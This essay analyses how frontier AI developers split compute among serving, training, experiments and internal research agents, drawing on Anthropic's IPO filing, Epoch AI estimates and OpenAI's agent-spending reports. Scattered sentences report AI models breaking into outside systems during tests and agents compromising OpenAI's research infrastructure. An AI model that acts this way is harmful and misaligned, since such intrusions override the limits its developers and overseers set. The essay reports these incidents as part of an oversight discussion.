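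Cheaper serving explains much more. Cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. At the old rate, 2026's sales would have cost $14.3 billion to serve, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Without this change, the company could not have given two thirds of its compute to other work. Some of the drop may reflect higher prices or more profitable products rather than efficiency. Outsiders can't easily separate these effects, and Anthropic itself says its September models cost customers less because of "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency".

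More efficient serving explains how the compute became available, but not why Anthropic put much of it into research instead of serving the customers it was turning away. The best explanation is that efficiency made a large research share possible and a long-term bet determined its size. Anthropic's stated strategy supports this. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve AI systems, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

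It is less certain when the developer made the decisions that the share reflects. Anthropic told investors that it buys most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that the amount "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". The total available in early 2026 therefore reflects forecasts from 2024 and 2025, although managers could still change how they divided it. One-off events also change the share. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a powerful new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and suspended some higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems during tests. An analyst who saw research compute fall during such a pause could easily mistake a security measure for a loss of interest in research.

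### What the capacity contracts add

Spending lines describe the past, while contracts for future capacity give a rival some idea of what comes next. Anthropic disclosed these in unusual detail, with amounts and dates:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Only on default |
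| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; full capacity due December 2026 | Yes, with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
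| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Rijo reports the Google amount from the November amendment, and Tom's Hardware reports the rest from the original filing. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for more Google-designed chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

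Adding up such a list is risky because it mixes minimums, maximums and estimates. In October, several outlets calculated a total of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warned that this was not Anthropic's figure and that readers should not treat it as a fixed liability. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic had left its table of obligations, including the total, blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing.

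The November amendment listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A later version raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These totals exclude another $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price. The fixed commitments in the original table, which leaves out AMD and the later Google chips, add up to about $637 billion. Adding the increase in the Google contract still leaves roughly $250 billion of the company's total unaccounted for. Interest on leases might explain part of that, but a rival would suspect large deals that the filing does not describe.

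The timing of the payments is more informative than their total. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months of the end of September 2026, and $447.5 billion in all before the end of 2030. The third-quarter compute bill, multiplied by four, is about $39 billion. The next year's commitments are nearly 1.8 times that rate, before counting any short-term capacity Anthropic had yet to rent. The payments due after that year average about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030, or three times the third-quarter rate.

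A rival would compare this with past growth. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The signed contracts imply slower growth than that, but they are closer to a minimum than a forecast. Spending also understates growth in computing power if newer chips do more work per dollar.

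Individual contracts can suggest dates. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI agreement costs about $3.1 billion a month, so this one supplier could charge nearly as much in a quarter as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that would be new spending, because SpaceX's prospectus, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted in May, had disclosed an earlier version of the arrangement at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, also with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic was already paying that price over the summer, the expansion adds about $5.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic's rivals learned about its capacity from the SpaceX prospectus five months before they could read Anthropic's own filing.

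The short notice period suggests that Anthropic wanted a lot of capacity for the winter of 2026–27 without being committed to it. It could be preparing a large training run, expecting a surge of customers, or covering the gap until its Broadcom chips arrive. The delivery schedule gives some support to the last explanation. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes lenders releasing money for one set of those chips in about 16 stages over just more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. A rival can use that schedule to estimate roughly when Anthropic's capacity will grow.

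None of the contracts shows how Anthropic will use the chips. If two thirds of the $69.8 billion went to training, research and internal use, as in early 2026, those activities would get about $46 billion in a year. But Anthropic can freely move capacity between uses, and there is no reason to expect the old share to hold.

The contracts may make later research shares harder to interpret. Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity whether or not customers want it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that a company that buys for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold growth could go bankrupt. If the shortfall were milder, Anthropic would have chips it could neither return nor use for paying customers. It would probably use them for research, and the research share would rise because sales had disappointed. An analyst who had concluded from the 2026 figures that a high share shows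 confidence would then misinterpret the rise.

### What the filing withholds

Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates compute among training, research and serving. An outsider cannot tell whether research has a guaranteed minimum, whether teams bid against each other, or who gives up compute when customers hit their limits. Knowing the allocation rule would probably be more valuable to a competitor than knowing one past split, because it would help predict future splits. The company also does not disclose its capacity in gigawatts or how it divides its work between types of chip.

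The larger gap is that the filing doesn't break down the remaining $5.93 billion, which covers final training runs, experiments, and the agents that Anthropic's own staff use. An overseer therefore cannot calculate the ratio of internal inference to external serving. External serving, including free users, was at most about $3 billion. On these figures, internal inference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that amount. The filing reveals the balance between research and products, which interests rivals, but almost nothing about this ratio, which is the main question for oversight.

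Other statements in the prospectus suggest that automation is well advanced. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Rijo reports that the amendment adds a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. These statements are reasons to want the internal inference figure, but they don't show how much compute the agents use.

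The accounts are also of little help in checking whether a company keeps a promise. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei pledged that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Anthropic could halt a training run and reassign the chips to research agents without changing any of the line items used here.

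Two invented companies show how much the remainder can hide. Both spend $5.93 billion on it and $3 billion on external serving:

| Use | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $4.00 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Experiments | $1.50 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Internal inference | $0.43 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Internal inference as a share of external serving | 14% | 100% |

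Company A and Company B could have identical published accounts even if Company A puts most of its research compute into a few large models and Company B runs as much inference for its own staff as for all its customers.

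## Separating final training runs from experiments

Company A and Company B differ mostly in how much of the remainder goes into final training runs. Anthropic's prospectus does not break down its remainder, but Epoch AI's researchers have estimated the division for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They take a developer's total spending on research and development compute and subtract their estimate of what its released models cost to train. They treat the rest as spending on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research.

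This is an example of differencing, which means recovering a withheld figure by combining a disclosed one with other public information. If a developer publishes its research total, outsiders who can estimate the cost of its final training runs can also work out a rough split between those runs and experiments. The cost is easier to estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

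### From a model's size to its cost

The estimate begins with the amount of arithmetic it took to train each model. For transformers, the design behind most current language models, Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training data. The factor of 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

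Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into a cost with the formula from the first section. They divide the total by the FLOP one chip achieves in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price.

The estimate uses the peak speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run costs about $7.6 million.

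Outsiders rarely know the real utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for most training and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The same model would cost $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $16.9 million at 15% and $3.00. To see how such errors combine, they ran 50,000 simulations, each drawing one utilisation and one price at random. They applied the same two values to every model because they reasoned that both depend more on market conditions than on the individual project. The errors therefore don't average out over several models, and these two assumptions alone leave a developer's final-run share uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

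The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilisation of 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%. The geometric mean of the appendix range is about a third of that of the main text's range, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much using the appendix figures. The discrepancy probably mattered little while post-training was a small part of a final run, but it could change the result for newer models.

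### Results for three developers

Denain and Wu published their results in March 2026. They took the research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from the prospectuses the two companies issued before listing in Hong Kong, and reused an older estimate by Epoch AI for OpenAI.

| Developer | Spending period | Release dates of the models counted | Research compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
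| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | About $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | About $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | About $189 million |

The release period is set three months later than the spending period because a developer pays for a training run before it releases the model. Three months is a rough allowance, and a single large model released near the boundary, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, can change the result a great deal.

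Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000–100,000 H100 chips for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The chip estimate was based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, or four fifths of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. If OpenAI had released the model one quarter later, the matching rule would have excluded it, and the final-run share for 2024 would have dropped from 9.6% to about 2%, even with no change in the computing work done.

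If all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges, GPT-4.5 cost $130 million, or about 3% of the research total. If all three are at the high end, it cost $1.2 billion, or 24%. Neither extreme is likely, and even the higher one leaves most of the money for other research.

OpenAI's total is uncertain too. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", an accounting charge that spreads a cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending and a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI spreads the cost over four years, the total is $7 billion and the final-run share is about 7%. The reports also relied on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

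The prospectuses are better evidence, though their compute figures don't cover exactly the same things. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, so its bills should cover all of it. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its disclosed figure includes only fees to outside compute suppliers. Its true total is therefore somewhat higher than $216 million, and its final-run share somewhat lower than 12.3%. If the factor-of-two error from utilisation and price applies to Z.ai, its share could be from about 6% to 25%.

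MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, the company's family of video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5–51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and developers tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. The estimate is a sensible guess, and it accounts for a tenth or more of the company's research compute.

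Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's final-run share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This nearly matches Z.ai's share, but it understates the share for MiniMax's other models because it removes Hailuo's training compute from the numerator and leaves the compute for Hailuo experiments in the denominator. If those experiments and training runs used a third of MiniMax's research compute, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the corrected share for the other models would be about 18%.

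Final training runs probably made up a minority of research compute at all three developers, despite enormous differences in the developers' size. The exact percentages are too uncertain to rank the developers.

### Looking for a newer OpenAI figure

The 9.6% figure is a 2024 estimate, and OpenAI has changed substantially since then. Its compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The finances of AI* lists the group's financial research up to November 2026 but no updated estimate of final training runs. When Epoch AI published its data on AI chip users in September 2026, it still referred readers to the 2024 estimate.

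*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. These totals are newer than the $5 billion in the table but can't replace it, because they cover all research costs, including staff.

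The accounts narrow the range for OpenAI's research compute spending in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion, recorded under research and development. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models, but it could just as well include experiments, since both run on rented chips. If the whole payment was for compute, OpenAI's research compute cost at least $10.59 billion that year and less than $19.18 billion. Epoch AI had used an earlier projection of about $9 billion.

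OpenAI would have had to spend at least $1 billion on final training runs to keep their share at 9.6%. That is about twice the 2024 estimate, yet the new flagship model released in this period, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. The share has therefore probably fallen, but OpenAI also released many other models in those months, and nobody has published an estimate of what they cost. The 9.6% figure is two years out of date, so rivals can't rely on it as a guide to OpenAI's current policy.

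### Do followers need fewer experiments?

These percentages might indicate how much a developer learns from others. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work, but a company behind it can read the leader's papers, hear rumours, study how the leader's models behave, or train on their output. Even knowing that something is possible saves it from exploring dead ends. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs and less for experiments.

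MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused the company of large-scale distillation, or training its own model on a stronger model's answers, and counted more than 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude. But Z.ai is also a follower, with less than a twentieth of OpenAI's research compute, and its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's figure. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because there are only three cases and the estimates have wide margins of error.

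The evidence from MiniMax is weaker than it first appears, because its high share comes largely from Hailuo, a video model, while Claude produces text. Training on Claude's answers could have reduced the experiments MiniMax needed for its language models, but would have helped little with video. The distillation campaign would also have had to happen early enough to help with models released in 2025.

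A deeper problem is that learning from a leader can also make final runs cheaper. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on its final run, so the final run is 10% of the total. If a follower needs only half as many experiments, it spends $45 million on experiments and $10 million on its final run, and the final run's share rises to 18%. If distillation also halves the cost of the final run to $5 million, the share falls back to 10%, even though the follower has learned more from the leader than it did without distillation.

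This second saving may be large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several times over. It also compares two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative, but if the gap is even roughly right, a follower can shrink its final run as well as its experiments.

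Copying an idea also takes work. A small academic team reproduced much of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. The result, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on an accuracy test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Knowing what a leader had achieved evidently helped, but the team still had to work out its own method. The same may be true of MiniMax and Z.ai, which by Denain and Wu's estimates spend several times as much on other research as on final runs. Epoch AI takes this spending as a sign that ideas spreading from the frontier have not removed the need for experiments.

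A better test would follow several developers for years, using the same definitions, to see whether the share of compute they use for final training runs changes as they approach the frontier. Until someone has that data, a rival should be wary of reading a low share as a sign of original research or a high one as a sign of copying, because product mix and release dates can produce either share.

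### The bet behind GPT-5

Splitting final runs into pre-training and post-training would reveal much more about strategy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example of what a rival could have learned. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-number generation of GPT, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 had months earlier.

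Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then OpenAI and others found ways to train reasoning models that made additional post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match its old performance with $20 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is a round number, about half of what Epoch AI's earlier ranges imply for GPT-4.5.)

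Scaling up a small post-training budget was also much cheaper than scaling up a large pre-training budget by the same factor. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training data and time, while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

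The next table shows how this change might have looked in a compute split. The research totals are Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and its projection for 2025, and the pre-training costs come from its illustration. The $40 million for post-training is invented, and the table leaves out all other released models.

| Use | Around GPT-4.5 | Around GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | $200 million | $20 million |
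| Post-training | $2 million | $40 million |
| All other research compute | $4,798 million | $8,940 million |
| Total research compute | $5,000 million | $9,000 million |

A rival who saw only the total would learn only that OpenAI's research was growing. If OpenAI also reported final runs as a single line, the rival would see them fall from $202 million to $60 million, which could mean a delay, a failed flagship or a cheaper method. If OpenAI reported pre-training and post-training separately, the rival would see that pre-training had fallen by 90% while post-training had grown twentyfold. That would leave little doubt that OpenAI was betting on a better return from post-training.

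A rival could act on this by hiring specialists in reinforcement learning or buying more training tasks. If post-training compute stopped growing while total research compute kept rising, the rival might also suspect that OpenAI was short of suitable data or struggling to make the method work on larger models. Evidence of either problem would help the rival estimate how soon the next model could arrive.

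Regular reports would make such forecasts easier. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of pre-training equals it after eight months, and further growth then requires a large increase in the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within about a year and OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. A rival that saw the split each quarter could have tracked post-training compute as it approached pre-training compute and estimated when the rapid growth would end.

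But a published split leaks only what it adds to other evidence, and much was already public. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so rivals knew that reasoning methods worked. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced them within about two weeks. If this is even roughly true, rivals learned the technique from the product far faster than they could have from a quarterly report. Epoch AI published its account of the change in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, without an official split. OpenAI's rivals lacked early confirmation of how heavily it was backing post-training over pre-training, and a detailed split from the first half of 2025 could have given them that.

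For most oversight purposes, the additional detail helps little. It does not show how much of the research is done by AI systems or how much compute goes to safety. It would matter if a developer had promised to limit one type of training, such as reinforcement learning. The compute used for final runs is also an unreliable guide on its own, because GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. An overseer who tracked only final runs might have thought OpenAI was slowing down when its research compute was probably growing by 80% or more.

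Even if a developer reports compute for final training runs and experiments separately, what counts as training compute is debatable. Epoch AI points out that a developer could use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used for the larger model. If it does, the apparent fall in training compute could be much smaller.

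### What an experiment total leaves out

OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on other research compute in 2024, which is by far the largest amount in Denain and Wu's estimate and probably the least informative to a rival. The total includes successful ideas and failures, as well as small trials and large runs that confirmed what researchers already suspected, so a rival couldn't use it to tell a failed flagship model from a thousand useful small experiments.

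The amount of compute an experiment uses also doesn't show how valuable it was. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines innovations used in five leading open models and adds up the operations used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The compute was negligible for some innovations and could not be calculated for others because the papers gave too little information. The study counts only what the original papers reported, so it misses earlier failures and any later tests at larger scale. Still, it shows that an experiment using little compute can produce an idea that leading developers adopt.

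Some innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute as models grow. A developer may find such an idea cheaply and then spend much more checking that it still works in a large model. A rival that saw only the total spending could not tell this from a long search that found nothing.

If a developer broke the total down by subject and reported that a third of its experiments concerned agents that work for days without supervision, and only 2% concerned video, a rival would know where to concentrate its own search. The rival still wouldn't know which methods had worked, but it would have far fewer to try. Denain and Wu's warning about cheap imitation therefore applies much more strongly to a subject breakdown than to a total.

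The timing of changes in a developer's compute split can reveal something about its plans, even if outsiders don't know what its experiments are about. Suppose experiments take 60% of a developer's research compute for three quarters, then fall to 35% as pre-training jumps. Its researchers have probably settled on a design for the next large model. A rival could then start estimating when the model will be ready, though it would learn nothing about the design.

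## Reading the compute used by internal research agents

A rival may infer from a fall in experiments that a design is settled, but not whether people or AI agents did the research. For that, outsiders need figures on internal inference, which is the sign of research automation. Anthropic's prospectus included internal inference in a much larger remainder instead of reporting it separately, while OpenAI has published some figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI has set the standard for openness about internal AI use, with Google starting to follow and Anthropic behind.

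### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how its research staff were using coding agents by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

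The 3.1 figure measures running time. In *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday and warns that it does not mean researchers get 3.1 times as much done.

OpenAI's definition of "researcher" includes everyone in its research organisation, even people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median for scientists alone could be higher or lower. The data cover most but not all agent use, so actual use was somewhat higher. OpenAI does not say how many people it counted.

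The dollar amounts are what a customer would pay for the same work at the published prices of OpenAI's API, the service through which outside programmers use its models. As The Rundown AI points out, they don't show what OpenAI itself pays. If OpenAI's costs are close to Anthropic's 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it spent about $90 on inference priced at $600.

That ratio also changes over time. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its models helped cut serving costs by 20%. After such a saving, the same $600 represents less compute. When prices fall, it represents more. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September. If OpenAI's list prices fell as fast, its dollar figures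 understate the growth in tokens by about half, but if its researchers switched to a newer and more expensive model, the figures overstate it.

OpenAI argues that the law should require this kind of reporting, so that AI companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It plans to keep publishing even without such a law, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". It published two percentiles and no total, and does not say which figures it considers proprietary.

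### Recovering a total from two percentiles

Withholding the total protects it less than it might seem. In many organisations a few people use far more of a resource than everyone else, and statisticians often describe such cases with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each person's use follows a bell curve. Two percentiles are enough to fix the whole curve:

σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.2816 ≈ 1.92

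mean = 600 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

Here σ measures how widely use is spread, and 1.2816 is how many standard deviations the 90th percentile lies above the middle of a bell curve. The heaviest users raise the mean to more than six times the median. At that mean, use by 1,000 researchers every day of the year would cost about $1.4 billion at API prices.

The headcount, the number of days and the lognormal shape are all assumptions. This table changes one at a time:

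| Assumption | Mean use per researcher per day | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 1,000 researchers, 365 days | $3,800 | $1.4 billion |
| 500 researchers | $3,800 | $0.7 billion |
| 2,000 researchers | $3,800 | $2.8 billion |
| 250 working days | $3,800 | $0.9 billion |
| Nobody uses more than $50,000 a day | $3,000 | $1.1 billion |
| No assumed shape, lowest possible use | $940 | $0.3 billion |

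The last row is a true minimum for 1,000 researchers over 365 days. It is the total if half of them use nothing, the next 40% use exactly $600, and the top tenth use exactly $7,000. There is no maximum, because a few people could use any amount. On the lognormal curve, the top tenth account for about three quarters of the total, but OpenAI did not say how much more than $7,000 they use.

A rival could narrow the range with the 3.1 agent-workdays, which is an average and so doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. That is 24.8 agent-hours, so a mean of $3,800 a day works out to about $150 per agent-hour, and the $940 minimum to about $38. Any company that runs coding agents knows roughly what an agent-hour costs at list prices. If it costs $60, the mean is about $1,500 a day and the total for 1,000 researchers is around $0.5 billion.

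The total also gives a rough idea of the agents' share of research compute. At 15 cents per dollar, $1.4 billion of inference costs about $0.2 billion to run. That is 2% of the $10.6 billion in research and development expenses that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, and its research budget for 2026 was probably larger. Even at 50 cents per dollar, the share would be under 7%. So despite the large sums per person, research agents probably used a small part of OpenAI's research compute in August, not counting the experiments they launched.

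OpenAI released newer figures in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The September amounts below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the last two rows repeat the lognormal calculation:

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median per day | $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
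| 90th percentile per day | $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Implied mean per day | $3,800 | $5,000 | $11,400 |
| Implied yearly total for 1,000 researchers | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion |

The implied total tripled in two months. A rival can calculate this growth without knowing the true headcount, because using the same wrong headcount in every column doesn't affect the growth rate. The monthly changes are less reliable. The median grew faster than the 90th percentile from August to September and more slowly from September to October, so a rival following only the median would misjudge the total in both months.

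### Recovering a split from three percentages

The September report also reveals part of OpenAI's training split. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted the unreleased GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

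OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, but the three percentages determine the ratio between the two groups. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the change and O is the allocation to other models:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads before 7 August and about 11% a week later. For a rival, the earlier share isn't a reliable measure of Astra's normal priority, because OpenAI had restricted its training systems on 20 July after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Most of the Astra runs between then and 6 August tested safety and security improvements.

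The 85% is the useful number for an overseer because it shows that restricting one model can leave total research compute almost unchanged. This matters to anyone checking a promise to slow down. OpenAI could have made that point without the other two percentages.

### From a growth rate to a date

A single month's spending doesn't tell a rival much about timing, but a growth rate seems to. Tunguz, an investor, took a figure of $14 a day for the median researcher in late March from OpenAI's report. The increase to $600 by mid-August is about 43-fold in 141 days:

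doubling time = days × ln 2 ÷ ln(end ÷ start) ≈ 26 days

The $14 figure is doubtful. It doesn't appear in the report's text, which gives the monthly values only in a chart. Willison (2026) describes the same line as close to zero through February, about $50 by April, and about $150 by June. A median of $14 in late March would have had to more than triple within days to reach $50 by April. Starting from $50 on 1 April, the doubling time is 38 days.

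An analyst could use either rate to project when agents' compute use would equal the entire 2025 research budget. If agents used 2% of OpenAI's research compute in mid-August, as estimated above, their use would have to double between five and six times. That would happen in January 2027 at 26 days per doubling, or in March at 38 days. A rival might read this as the date when OpenAI's research becomes mostly automated.

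The 26-day doubling time held up reasonably well for two months. It projects median daily use per researcher to rise from its mid-August level to about $3,000 by mid-October, and OpenAI reported $2,400. The same rate gives a median of $3 billion a day by March 2028, when a thousand researchers at that level would use several times the output of the world economy.

The projection breaks down partly because it starts from almost nothing. A researcher can go from $14 to $28 a day by giving an agent one more small job, but going from $2,400 to $4,800 requires finding much more work worth delegating. Growth was also uneven. Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* gives a median of $162 for July, hardly more than Willison's figure for June. The median then nearly quadrupled in about a month. Between September and October, it grew at a rate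 that would double it every 43 days.

Willison guesses that the jump in late July happened when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the jump was a one-off step and is weak evidence about the trend. A chart of spending would also have leaked when staff began using an unreleased model. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's restrictions on training, which began on 20 July, left chips idle, and some of these may have gone to running agents.

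Much of the early growth also came from researchers starting to use agents, and that source of growth runs out once they all have. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update. Further growth has to come from more agents per researcher or more compute per agent, and somebody or something has to check what the agents produce.

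The supply of chips sets a firmer limit. OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled during 2025, doubling about every seven months. Agent use can double every month only while it takes up a small part of the fleet. After that, each doubling takes a lot of compute away from training, experiments or customers. OpenAI couldn't easily rent more compute to avoid this, because demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

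### Spending and research progress

Even if agent spending kept doubling, research would not necessarily speed up with it. From March to October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Median spending rose at least 48-fold over about the same period, even using the higher starting figure of $50. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

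Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates this at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and finds that it grew slowly between June and October. This is good evidence that agents are still unreliable on long tasks, but weaker evidence that they add little to research, since an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot.

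Converting faster work into faster progress is harder still. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent among 130 research employees polled in March reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was lower. It also claimed that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an increase about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making staff about five times faster would be enough. These estimates differ eightfold, so even a perfect measure of how much agents help each researcher would leave the date of that doubling very uncertain.

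The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the change to AI. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

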